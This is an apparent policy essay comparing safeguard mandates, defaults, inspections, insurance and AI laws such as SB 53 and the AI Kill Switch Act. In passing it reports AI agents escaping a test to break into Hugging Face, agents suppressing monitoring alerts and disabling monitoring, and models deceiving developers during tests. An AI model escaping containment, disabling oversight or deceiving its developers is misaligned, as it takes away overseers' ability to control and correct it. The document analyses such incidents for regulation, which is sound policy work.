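In 2013 Microsoft began to require an extra means of identification for every consumer account more than 60 days old. Several of its teams expected users to hate the change. Microsoft says that account hacking then fell by more than 80% and that customer retention rose by more than 5%, partly because people who forgot their passwords could now get back in. Microsoft had an interest in presenting its decision favorably and had no control group, but it would have been hard to miss a large loss of customers. Product teams that expect an approval step to drive users away may also be overestimating how much users will object.

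Microsoft has also made it easier to find out what a safeguard will disrupt. When it began to roll out stricter login policies in 2023, it ran each one for 90 days in a mode that recorded what the policy would have blocked without blocking anything. An AI supplier could test tighter limits on an agent's permissions in the same way. After three months, the customer would have a list of the actions those limits would have blocked, which is much of what it would have learned from an expensive review.

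Microsoft went beyond defaults, reporting in November 2025 that multi-factor authentication was mandatory for all users of Azure, its cloud computing service.

### How much smaller nudges are at scale

Published trials make nudges look more effective than they usually are. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares nudge trials published in academic journals with all 126 trials run by two of the largest "nudge units" in the United States, teams that test small changes to government services. The nudge units' trials covered 23 million people.

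Nudges in the journals raised the share of people doing what the researchers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, a relative increase of about a third. Those in the nudge units raised it by an average of 1.4 points, a relative increase of 8%. A government letter encouraging 1,000 companies to test their backups would lead 87 more companies to do so at the journal average, and 14 more at the nudge-unit average.

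DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication explains about 70% of the gap between the effects found in academic and government trials. Academic trials were often small, so chance alone produced some very large and some very small effects, and the large ones were more likely to be published. Most of the remaining gap came from differences in the kinds of nudge that academics and governments tried.

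One of the two units worked mainly on letters and emails from city governments, such as those asking residents to pay bills on time. The 1.4-point gain therefore better predicts the effect of a reminder or a reworded warning than that of a default. It is still useful for judging the evidence on defaults, because journals prefer striking results there too. A letter costs so little that a 1.4-point gain can be worthwhile, but a gain of that size would leave most of the shortfall in place.

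Economists later followed up 73 of these city trials, in one of the few studies of whether organizations adopt changes they have tested themselves. The cities kept the tested change after only 27% of the trials, and strong results made little difference. They were much more likely to keep a change to a letter they already sent than to keep sending a new one. The economists attributed this to organizational inertia. A safeguard built into software a company already runs therefore has a better chance of lasting than one that needs a new routine, however well the pilot went.

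### The behavioural risk audit

Meyer and Kunreuther propose using a "behavioural risk audit" to choose among nudges. For each of the six biases, from myopia to herding, a planner writes down how it distorts people's beliefs about a particular risk, what mistake results and which remedy might correct it. Under amnesia, the audit for floods lists fading memories of past floods, the resulting failure to renew insurance, and a remedy of policies that last several years and renew automatically.

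An AI company could treat untested backups in the same way, by scheduling the test automatically and letting only a named manager cancel it.

The audit improves on giving advice at random because the planner must identify the mistake before choosing a remedy. But Meyer and Kunreuther report no trial of it. The tests of longer time horizons and defaults support two of its remedies, but they don't show whether planners who complete the audit choose better remedies than those who don't. The method also assumes that a bias is to blame. A start-up that skips a safeguard because outsiders would bear the loss has no bias to correct, but the audit's six rows will probably lead the planner to report one anyway.

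A large company could run a fairly simple trial. It would choose half of its departments at random to carry out the audit and give the other half the same staff time to improve their safeguards however they liked. A year later, it would measure how many departments in each group could restore a backup on request.

### The chemical industry's voluntary code

American chemical makers set up the Responsible Care programme after the 1984 disaster in Bhopal, India, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands. Members of the industry's main trade association promised to follow codes of practice on pollution, safety and dealings with the public. At first, no outsider checked whether companies complied, and the association did not expel those that failed to.

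*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies. Lenox told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the study covered about 1,500 companies and adjusted for each plant's size and product type. Members reduced their pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole.

King and Lenox tested two rival predictions about voluntary codes. Supporters expect the codes to spread good habits, because companies don't want to look worse than their peers. Critics expect careless companies to join for the reputation and change nothing. The results favoured the critics, and King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

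The comparison has weaknesses. Companies were not randomly assigned to the trade association, and those with bad reputations may have had more reason to join. The pollution figures were the companies' own estimates, which the government rarely checked. But later researchers controlled more carefully for differences between members and other companies, and they also found no improvement from membership. In several of their estimates, toxicity-weighted pollution from members' plants rose 7% to 9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

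A voluntary programme in Ohio did better. The state invited some of its factories to join an effort to cut toxic emissions, and those invited reduced their air pollution whether or not they joined. They presumably inferred that the regulator had noticed them. The researchers also found that the degree of regulatory attention seemed to matter, so the results are stronger evidence for supervision than for voluntary participation.

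Both studies concern organizations, which makes them more relevant to AI developers than most of the research on nudges. The promises that AI companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards resemble early Responsible Care in having no outside check and no penalty. However, a few companies dominate AI development and journalists watch them closely, while Responsible Care covered many obscure firms. But the chemical firms had to report their emissions plant by plant, and no AI developer has to publish anything comparable about its logs.

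### Compulsory flood insurance and Florida's building code

Since 1973, American law has required banks to make sure that borrowers buy flood insurance for many mortgages on property with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year. *Understanding the Role of Home Equity in Flood Insurance Demand* found that such mandates raise the share of homeowners with insurance. *Climate Risk Perceptions and Demand for Flood Insurance* reports that fewer than 5% of people have it where the law does not require it.

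However, a 2006 RAND Corporation study estimated that only 75% to 80% of the homeowners subject to the rule obeyed it. About half of all homes in the high-risk zones lack flood insurance, partly because the rule does not apply to owners who have paid off their mortgages.

The difference between 5% and one-half overstates the effect of the law, because people in high-risk zones also have more reason to want insurance. Still, no nudge in the flood studies came close to 75%. The bank may check for insurance only when it issues the loan, and many policies lapse, so a one-time check is a poor way to enforce a safeguard that people have to renew.

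The protection that a building code adds to a house does not lapse in this way. Florida introduced a statewide code in 2002, a decade after Hurricane Andrew destroyed tens of thousands of homes. Economists compared insured wind damage from 2001 to 2010 for houses built before and after the change. They estimated that the code reduced losses by up to 72% and saved about $6 for every $1 it added to building costs. Newer houses also have newer roofs, which complicates the comparison, but the economists could account for age because their data covered houses built in many different years.

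Hurricane Andrew had shown that a building code achieves little without enforcement. The Miami area already had one of the strictest codes in the country, and investigators blamed much of the damage on builders who had ignored it and inspectors who had missed the violations. A local inspector has to approve each new house before anyone moves in. After that, the owner benefits from stronger roof fastenings without doing anything or even knowing they are there.

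The code applied to building firms, although the benefits went mostly to homeowners and their insurers. Suppliers of AI agents are in much the same position. They could install activity logs and a working stop function before a customer uses the product, and a rule for a few dozen suppliers would be easier to enforce than one for every bank and retailer that buys from them. The comparison doesn't hold for safeguards that depend on the customer's own staff, because a supplier can't decide who in the customer's office may use the stop function.

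### Random workplace inspections

The strongest evidence on organizations comes from workplace safety. Inspectors normally go where there has been an accident or a complaint, so inspected firms look more dangerous than others even if inspections help. California's safety regulator avoided this problem by choosing some firms in hazardous industries at random. In a 2012 study in *Science*, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson matched 409 of these randomly inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not picked.

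Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The gains lasted through the years after the inspection. The researchers found no sign that inspections cost jobs, reduced sales or put firms out of business, although the study could have missed a small effect.

The researchers measured injuries, so a firm could not do well simply by completing its paperwork. The improvement most likely came from inspectors pointing out hazards that managers had overlooked or from managers fearing a fine, but the researchers could not separate the two effects. If it came mainly from pointing out hazards, an adviser without legal powers would do nearly as well as an inspector. The American energy audits suggest that advice alone achieves less, since the advisers had no such powers and factories adopted only about half of their recommendations,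 but reducing injuries and reducing electricity bills are very different problems.

The 9.4% fall is small compared with Florida's 72%, but it resulted from a single visit and is an average over all kinds of injury, including many that an inspector could do nothing about.

Copying this study for AI would be difficult because serious failures are much rarer than workplace injuries. If 409 companies each had a 1% chance of a serious AI failure per year, they would have about four failures a year in total. A 10% reduction would prevent one failure every two and a half years, which no study of that size could distinguish from chance. Researchers would do better to measure something frequent, such as the share of agents with complete logs or how long staff take to stop one. They could also run the study among the thousands of businesses that use agents, since there are too few leading developers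 to divide into groups.

### Ontario's surgical checklists

The best warning about mandates comes from surgical safety checklists in hospitals. The surgical team makes a short series of checks aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity and count the sponges. The checklist takes a few minutes and guards against many different mistakes, so it is a general-purpose safeguard in almost the sense used here.

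The surgical safety checklist did well in early studies. A 2009 study followed its introduction at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to the United States. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and serious complications fell from 11% to 7%. A Dutch study the next year tested a longer checklist that ran from admission to discharge. Complications fell from 27 to 17 per 100 patients at the six hospitals that used it and did not change at five comparison hospitals.

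In 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began to require its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and three months after each hospital adopted the checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

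The study was large enough to rule out a benefit as large as the one in the eight-hospital study, which would have cut Ontario's death rate to about 0.38%. Its results were still compatible with a smaller benefit, up to a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death, or with a slight rise.

Defenders of the checklist answered that the hospitals had complied only on paper. In an editorial published with the study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably not used the checklist properly, and that three months was too short to learn how. The hospitals had reported nearly perfect compliance, which is hard to believe of a new routine in any large organization. When researchers watched operations at an American children's hospital, teams completed fewer than half of the checks on average, although the hospital's records showed full compliance.

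This reply could shield the checklist from any evidence, since any failure can be blamed on poor use, but two later studies make it more convincing. In a Norwegian trial, surgical units adopted the checklist in random order, with training, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a voluntary programme that included coaching and measurement over several years. Their death rate after surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8%, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose slightly. The 14 hospitals were presumably the keenest, so the programme may explain only part of the difference.

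The dispute is about whether checklists work, but Ontario's result is evidence of what requiring them does, whichever side is right. The province made hospitals report their checklist use, and they reported rates close to 100%. Knight Capital's chief executive similarly certified controls that the firm did not have. An AI company that had to report the share of its agents with a shutdown mechanism would probably also report a figure close to 100%.

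### Differences between the remedies that worked and those that did not

The table lists the main results. The study designs differ too much to rank the remedies by the size of the numbers alone.

| Remedy | Who had to act | Comparison | Result | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds over a longer period | Individuals | Randomized experiments | More people insured | Lasted through repeated choices in the study |
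| FloodReady by default | Individuals | Regions and dates | 12% to 32% bought it | Not measured at renewal |
| Login security by default | Organizations | Before and after | 1.8% to more than 25%, including the pandemic's effect | More than 80% of new customers kept it |
| Government letters and similar nudges | Mostly individuals | Randomized trials | 1.4 points | Cities kept 27% of the changes tested |
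| Responsible Care | Organizations | Members and non-members | Slower improvement than the industry | No gain to lose |
| Flood-insurance requirement | Individuals, through banks | Estimated compliance | 75% to 80% obeyed | Policies often lapse |
| Florida's building code | Builders | Older and newer houses | Losses up to 72% lower | Built into the house |
| Workplace inspections | Organizations | Random selection | 9.4% fewer injuries | Lasted for years |
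| Ontario's checklist reporting | Organizations | Before and after | No detectable benefit | Three months measured |

The largest and most lasting gains came where someone had to act only once, as when Microsoft switched on the login rule or a Florida builder fastened a roof. By contrast, people must decide every year whether to keep flood insurance, and a surgical team must choose several times a day to take the checklist seriously. Defaults therefore suit logging better than test restores or shutdown drills, which can be scheduled by default but still depend on people doing them properly each time.

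It also mattered whether anyone could see that the safeguard was in use. Microsoft's systems count how many people log in with a second step, and a building inspector can look at a roof before the plaster goes on. But nobody outside an operating theatre knows whether the team read the checklist aloud, and few outsiders could tell what a chemical company had done to keep its promises. An AI supplier can check automatically whether a customer's logs are running, but it can't easily check whether anyone reads them.

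Self-reports were unreliable wherever researchers could compare them with another source. Responsible Care relied on members' word and Ontario on hospitals' own figures, while in California inspectors visited in person. These cases differ in many other ways, and no study has randomly assigned organizations to inspection or self-report for the same safeguard, so the pattern rests on comparing different industries. Even so, reports from AI companies are unlikely to be much more reliable than those from hospitals.

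South Carolina is the main exception, because its hospitals kept up a repeated and mostly invisible routine without a legal requirement. They received coaching for several years and measured their own results. This approach takes far more staff time than a default or a letter, and the least willing hospitals did not take part or dropped out. A similar program for shutdown drills would need outside trainers to return regularly and run the drills with the staff on call, so the safeguard would no longer be cheap.

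## AI laws and bills on logging, access and shutdown

No law in force in December 2026 requires the leading AI developers to keep a shutdown mechanism and show an inspector that it works. The EU has passed detailed rules on logs and stop buttons, but they cover particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and lawmakers have postponed them. California and New York mainly require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A bill in the US Congress would require a shutdown mechanism, but it doesn't cover the kind of test that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

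### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets logging and shutdown rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications, score people's credit or help run a power grid. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires suppliers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Under Article 14, a person must be able to oversee the system, override its output and stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. The organization using the system must assign this oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it. These articles cover a bank's credit-scoring system but probably not its invoice-processing agent.

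The duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. Most suppliers will certify their own compliance, although national authorities can demand documents and logs. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

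Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had separate duties under EU law since August 2025. They must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft, but they can mostly choose which safeguards to use. The European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), and the law took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours in some cases, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. The attorney general can seek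 up to $1 million per violation, including when a company breaks its own framework. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in less than an hour. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million before passing the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires similar disclosures but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

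The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes closest to a real shutdown mandate. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. A covered company would have to be able to stop its AI system from running, cut off all users, suspend individual accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to take any of these steps. The company would also have 15 days to report a serious incident.

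The bill covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Fines reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for violations connected with an emergency order. A company at the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, so even the lower maximum fine would exceed that revenue. For a company earning $20 billion a year, the same fine is less than 4% of daily revenue.

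In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists 12 cosponsors, ten of them Democrats. Lieu wants to pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January, or he will have to reintroduce it. He will be in a better position to push for it then, because he is joining the Democratic leadership that sets the House's agenda.

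In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to have a shutdown mechanism before training began and to hire an outside auditor every year. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it focused on the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state announced next steps toward mandatory standards that November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

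Congress might override the state laws. A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules, but has not published the text. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also override state laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models.

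### Safeguards on paper and in use

In other industries, the mandates that worked best required the protection itself and required an inspector to check it. The table shows whether each AI rule requires both. It also shows whether the rule covers internal use and testing, and whether anyone has to practise using the safeguard, because the AI incidents suggest these matter too.

| Rule | What it requires | Internal use and testing | Practice | Inspection |
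|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Logs and a way to stop | Covers internal use, but not most testing before release | No drills specified | Mostly self-certified; authorities can investigate |
| SB 53 | Published framework and incident reports | Covers catastrophic risks from internal use | No drills specified | None routinely |
| RAISE Act | Published framework and incident reports | Similar to SB 53 | No drills specified | None routinely |
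| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown mechanism and incident reports | Excludes incidents during tests and systems not offered to others | No drills specified | Required only after an emergency order |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Shutdown mechanism and safety plan | Applied from the start of training | No drills specified | Yearly outside audit |

Of the American laws in force, SB 53 best covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from this use, though the summaries are confidential, according to the Assembly analysis. But the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a loss of control only if it injures or kills someone, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in. They must also report a model that deceives them, unless the deception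 happens during a test designed to provoke it. SB 53 might therefore not have required OpenAI to report the break-in.

The Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, it excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not be covered. The government could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had escaped. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI did not offer to anyone.

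The bill may fit the incident poorly because its sponsors wrote it before Hugging Face announced the break-in. The published draft is dated July 13, three days before the announcement (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). Congress could close most of the gap by extending the bill to any model that a large developer runs and any incident that affects a computer outside the test.

The revenue threshold could also leave out new models. A model launched in February 2027 will have earned nothing in 2026, so on a strict reading the bill would not cover it until January 2028. By then the company may have replaced it. The bill requires the Department of Homeland Security to update the definitions every year, so the department could avoid this problem by counting a family of models as one system.

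The bill does little to promote the other general-purpose safeguards. After an emergency order, a company would have to preserve its records of the system's activity, but the bill doesn't require it to keep any before then. The bill includes rollback only as an option for the department to consider, by moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version.

A company that never tests its shutdown mechanism might also escape punishment when the mechanism fails, because the bill forgives a violation caused by a technical defect if the company fixes the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The company could discover the fault during an emergency, repair it three weeks later and owe nothing. Forgiveness is sensible for faults found in drills, because staff can report them without fear of a fine. Limiting it to those faults would give companies a reason to hold drills.

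According to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), a state law that Newsom signed in September 2026 creates a system for certifying independent organizations to review AI models and sets standards for AI auditors. This should make competent inspectors easier to find, but certification does not by itself oblige anyone to give them access. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices about how to carry out SB 53 to influence AI rules in the rest of the country and abroad.

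### Objections to a shutdown mandate

*Skynet Panic or Power Grab?* (Charles, 2026) warns that a government could use a shutdown power against a company it dislikes. The bill's broad wording makes this danger serious. Covered incidents include any case outside of testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. An agent that changed its own permissions to finish a routine task might qualify. An administration in a dispute with a developer could therefore find a pretext for a shutdown order within days. The order would take effect at once, and the company's first appeal would be to the official who issued it. If that official did not answer within five days, the appeal would fail.

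The bill does include some protections. The response must be proportionate, the Secretary must consult two other officials and report to Congress, and the company can go to a federal appeals court. The government has also shown that it can get a model shut down without these steps. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users until July 1. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, Anthropic said the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

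Rep. Ted Lieu cites this episode as a reason for a clearer law, and his office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) calls the use of export law awkward and presents the bill as a solution. But a way around a model's safeguards would probably not count as a covered incident under the bill, because the model itself has not done anything unintended. The bill would also leave the export power in place, so a government could choose whichever law had fewer restrictions.

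Congress could address most of this objection by separating the requirement that companies be able to stop their own systems from the government's emergency power to order a shutdown. Companies need that ability whether or not the government can order them to use it. Legislators who distrust the emergency power could drop it, or let an order lapse after three days unless a judge extends it, and still require the shutdown mechanism.

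A shutdown mechanism is also a target for attackers. Suppose 10,000 businesses rely on one model and would each lose $20,000 a day without it. An attacker who gained control of the switch could cause $200 million of damage in a day. If the mandate raised the yearly chance of such an attack by 1 in 1,000, it would add $200,000 a year to expected losses. The benefits of faster shutdown would have to exceed that amount. A company can reduce the risk by requiring two people to approve a full stop and by letting staff stop one agent or cut off one customer at a time. Under the bill, the company controls the switch, and the government cannot operate it remotely.

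An AI agent might also interfere with the switch. According to Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI found in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The bill does not require companies to make the switch inaccessible to agents.

Some developers might object that the mandate is pointless because they can already shut down their models. Anthropic's suspension in June supports them, since it cut off all its customers. In July, OpenAI could stop the models it knew about, but it took days to find every place where they were running, and its staff had earlier decided not to stop a test. Requiring developers to have a shutdown switch would fix neither problem, but both would show up if the law required them to stop a randomly chosen system within an hour in front of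 an inspector.

Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, a group that supports the bill, argues that developers who can shut down their agents will release products faster and win more customers. If that is right, companies should build good shutdown mechanisms without a law, and those that have not are hurting themselves. A mandate is easier to justify by the harm that agents without good shutdown mechanisms could do to others, because customers' preferences may not reflect that harm.

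No mandate can recall a model once its weights are public, because anyone with enough computing power can run it and the developer can switch off only its own service. The same is true if a thief copies the weights. SB 1047 therefore applied its shutdown duty only to copies under the developer's control. Such a duty could even push a developer toward publishing its weights, because the duty wouldn't cover copies that others run.

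Lieu told CNBC in August that closed models, whose weights developers keep private, were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). A shutdown mandate would therefore still apply to the systems behind the best-documented incidents. For open models, the equivalent safeguard is a check before release, because access control doesn't work once the weights are public.

Rules for AI can also go out of date within a year or two. Because the Kill Switch Act measures computing at current prices, its threshold would cover fewer models as computing became cheaper. If prices halved each year, a training run that costs $300 million today would cost $75 million in two years, and the same model would no longer be covered. SB 53's threshold is a number of computing operations, so it covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. The Kill Switch Act would have its definitions updated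 every year, whereas under SB 53 a state department only recommends changes, which legislators must then pass, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

This objection applies less to general-purpose safeguards than to most AI rules. A list of dangerous abilities needs revising whenever models gain a new one, but a requirement to stop any system within an hour does not depend on what the system can do. The time limit may need to change as agents get faster.

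Compliance could also become paperwork, as it did at Knight Capital and in Ontario's hospitals. Current AI laws are vulnerable to this because they mostly require documents. SB 53 also penalizes companies for breaking their published frameworks, which gives their lawyers another reason to keep the frameworks vague. The best remedy is to measure performance instead, as in the ten-agent inspection suggested earlier. The bill's supporters could add such a test without changing anything else, though inspectors would need the skill to choose the systems and read the logs.

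### The California suit against OpenAI

Liability could give companies a reason to adopt safeguards without a regulator choosing which ones. It can also cover failures that the AI laws exclude, because a company can owe damages for harm that began in a test as well as harm that began in a product.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI tested models without proper oversight, knowing they were dangerous. It relies on two older laws not written for AI, one against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and one against public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares.

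Part of the first claim is that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, so a company that had promised less would be less exposed to it. The nuisance claim does not depend on promises, so if it succeeds, developers will have a reason to contain their tests regardless of what they have published.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles out one company over a problem every major AI developer has identified.

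The fines could be trivial or enormous, depending on how a court counts violations. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and it has named two OpenAI entities. If a court counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the two would owe $400,000 in total. If it instead counted each of a million misled customers, one defendant alone would owe $2.5 billion. The other remedies may be more important. California also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged violations, and a court order requiring the company to change its practices. Such an order could work much like a mandate for one company, enforced by a judge.

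Lawsuits have disadvantages as a way to spread safeguards. A case can take years, while developers replace their models every few months. Other companies learn what the court requires only if it issues a judgment, and the parties may settle first.

### Insurance

An insurer could turn a company's distant liability into a yearly premium that falls when the company adopts a safeguard. The owners of the start-up described earlier would not pay $200,000 a year for tighter access control that halved a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of doing $2 billion of damage. Suppose the law required the start-up to carry $500 million of liability insurance, and an insurer charged the expected payout of $500,000 a year. If the insurer halved the premium for companies with tighter access control, the start-up would save $250,000 a year, more than the controls cost, even though the insurance covered only a quarter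 of the possible damage.

The incentive disappears if the insurer cannot tell which companies have the safeguard. The insurer would have to charge them all the same premium, and an insured company would then have less reason to be careful than an uninsured one, because the insurer would pay for the damage.

Cyber insurers often ask whether a business uses multi-factor authentication, but they may not check the answer. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel an electronics manufacturer's policy after a ransomware attack on the company. Travelers alleged that the manufacturer had claimed to protect its servers with multi-factor authentication but used it only for its firewall. The manufacturer agreed to cancel the policy. The threat of losing cover gives companies a reason to answer honestly, but in this case the insurer discovered the missing safeguard only after the attack.

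Some insurers now sell cover for failures of AI agents, and at least one has agents audited before insuring them. There is little public evidence that insurers charge less to customers who keep complete logs or have a tested shutdown mechanism. Insurers have few past claims to use in estimating how much a safeguard reduces losses.

Insurers may be unable to cover very large losses. A coalition of advocacy groups sued five AI companies in November 2026, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have reasons to list every conceivable risk for investors, so the warning is not an estimate. But if the warning is right, compulsory insurance would help most with failures costing millions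 or a few billion dollars. For larger failures, the law would have to require the safeguard directly.

### Independent incident investigation

Lawsuits and companies' own reports are poor ways to learn why a safeguard was missing. The California complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted documents, while OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively. Whoever is right, a company facing penalties has a strong reason to withhold anything that might help the other side.

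Supporters of independent investigation often point to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. It can demand records and question witnesses, but it cannot fine anyone. US law also bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so an airline can explain a mistake to investigators with less fear of liability. Aircraft makers and airlines contribute technical experts, but the board decides what caused the crash. An equivalent board for AI could investigate without the company's invitation, which METR needed.

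The Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated the Microsoft intrusion, was the nearest American equivalent for computer security. It could not compel companies to give evidence, and the government dismissed all its members in January 2025. An AI board would need legal powers and a permanent staff that an administration could not easily remove.

An investigative body would also need records to examine. Aviation regulators require flight recorders in airliners, but American law does not require AI developers to keep comparable records of their tests. The EU has stronger rules for high-risk systems. After a serious incident, the supplier must investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

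Starting in January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of reported incidents, without naming companies. These summaries will help researchers count incidents, but not find out who saw an alert or why they let a test continue.

There may be too many AI incidents for a board to investigate each one the way investigators do with plane crashes. If one developer lost control of its agents more than 80 times, the industry could produce hundreds of cases a year. A board could fully investigate the most serious cases and take a random sample of the rest. The sample would show how often a safeguard stopped a small failure from growing. The board would have to keep some findings confidential, at least until developers had fixed the weaknesses.

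### Antitrust limits on joint commitments

Developers that fear falling behind a rival might accept a safeguard if everyone adopted it together, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A company cannot defend an unlawful agreement simply by arguing that it makes people safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that Congress had chosen competition, and that the society could not defend its ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

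An agreement to delay new models or limit computing power could run into the same difficulty, because customers would get fewer products or wait longer for them. An agreement to keep logs for six months or test a shutdown mechanism every quarter is much safer legally, so antitrust law is a poor reason for not keeping logs. The companies could still compete on price, quality and speed, and a court would weigh any harm to competition against the benefits. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies took a similar view of sharing information about cyber threats, saying it was unlikely to cause antitrust problems if companies did it properly.

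Enforcing a joint commitment is legally riskier than making one. Kunreuther and Heal suggested that airlines could refuse to accept bags from competitors that did not screen them. If the leading AI developers similarly refused to deal with a company that lacked certain safeguards, that company could accuse them of an illegal boycott. Large developers might also write a standard that only they could afford. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with supporters to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used safety code. The Supreme Court ruled that the antitrust laws applied to their conduct.

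Developers can lower the antitrust risk by letting an independent body write the standard and by asking the Justice Department in advance whether it would object, though a private company could still sue. A legal mandate avoids the problem because companies that each obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. It also binds developers that would have refused to sign a voluntary agreement.
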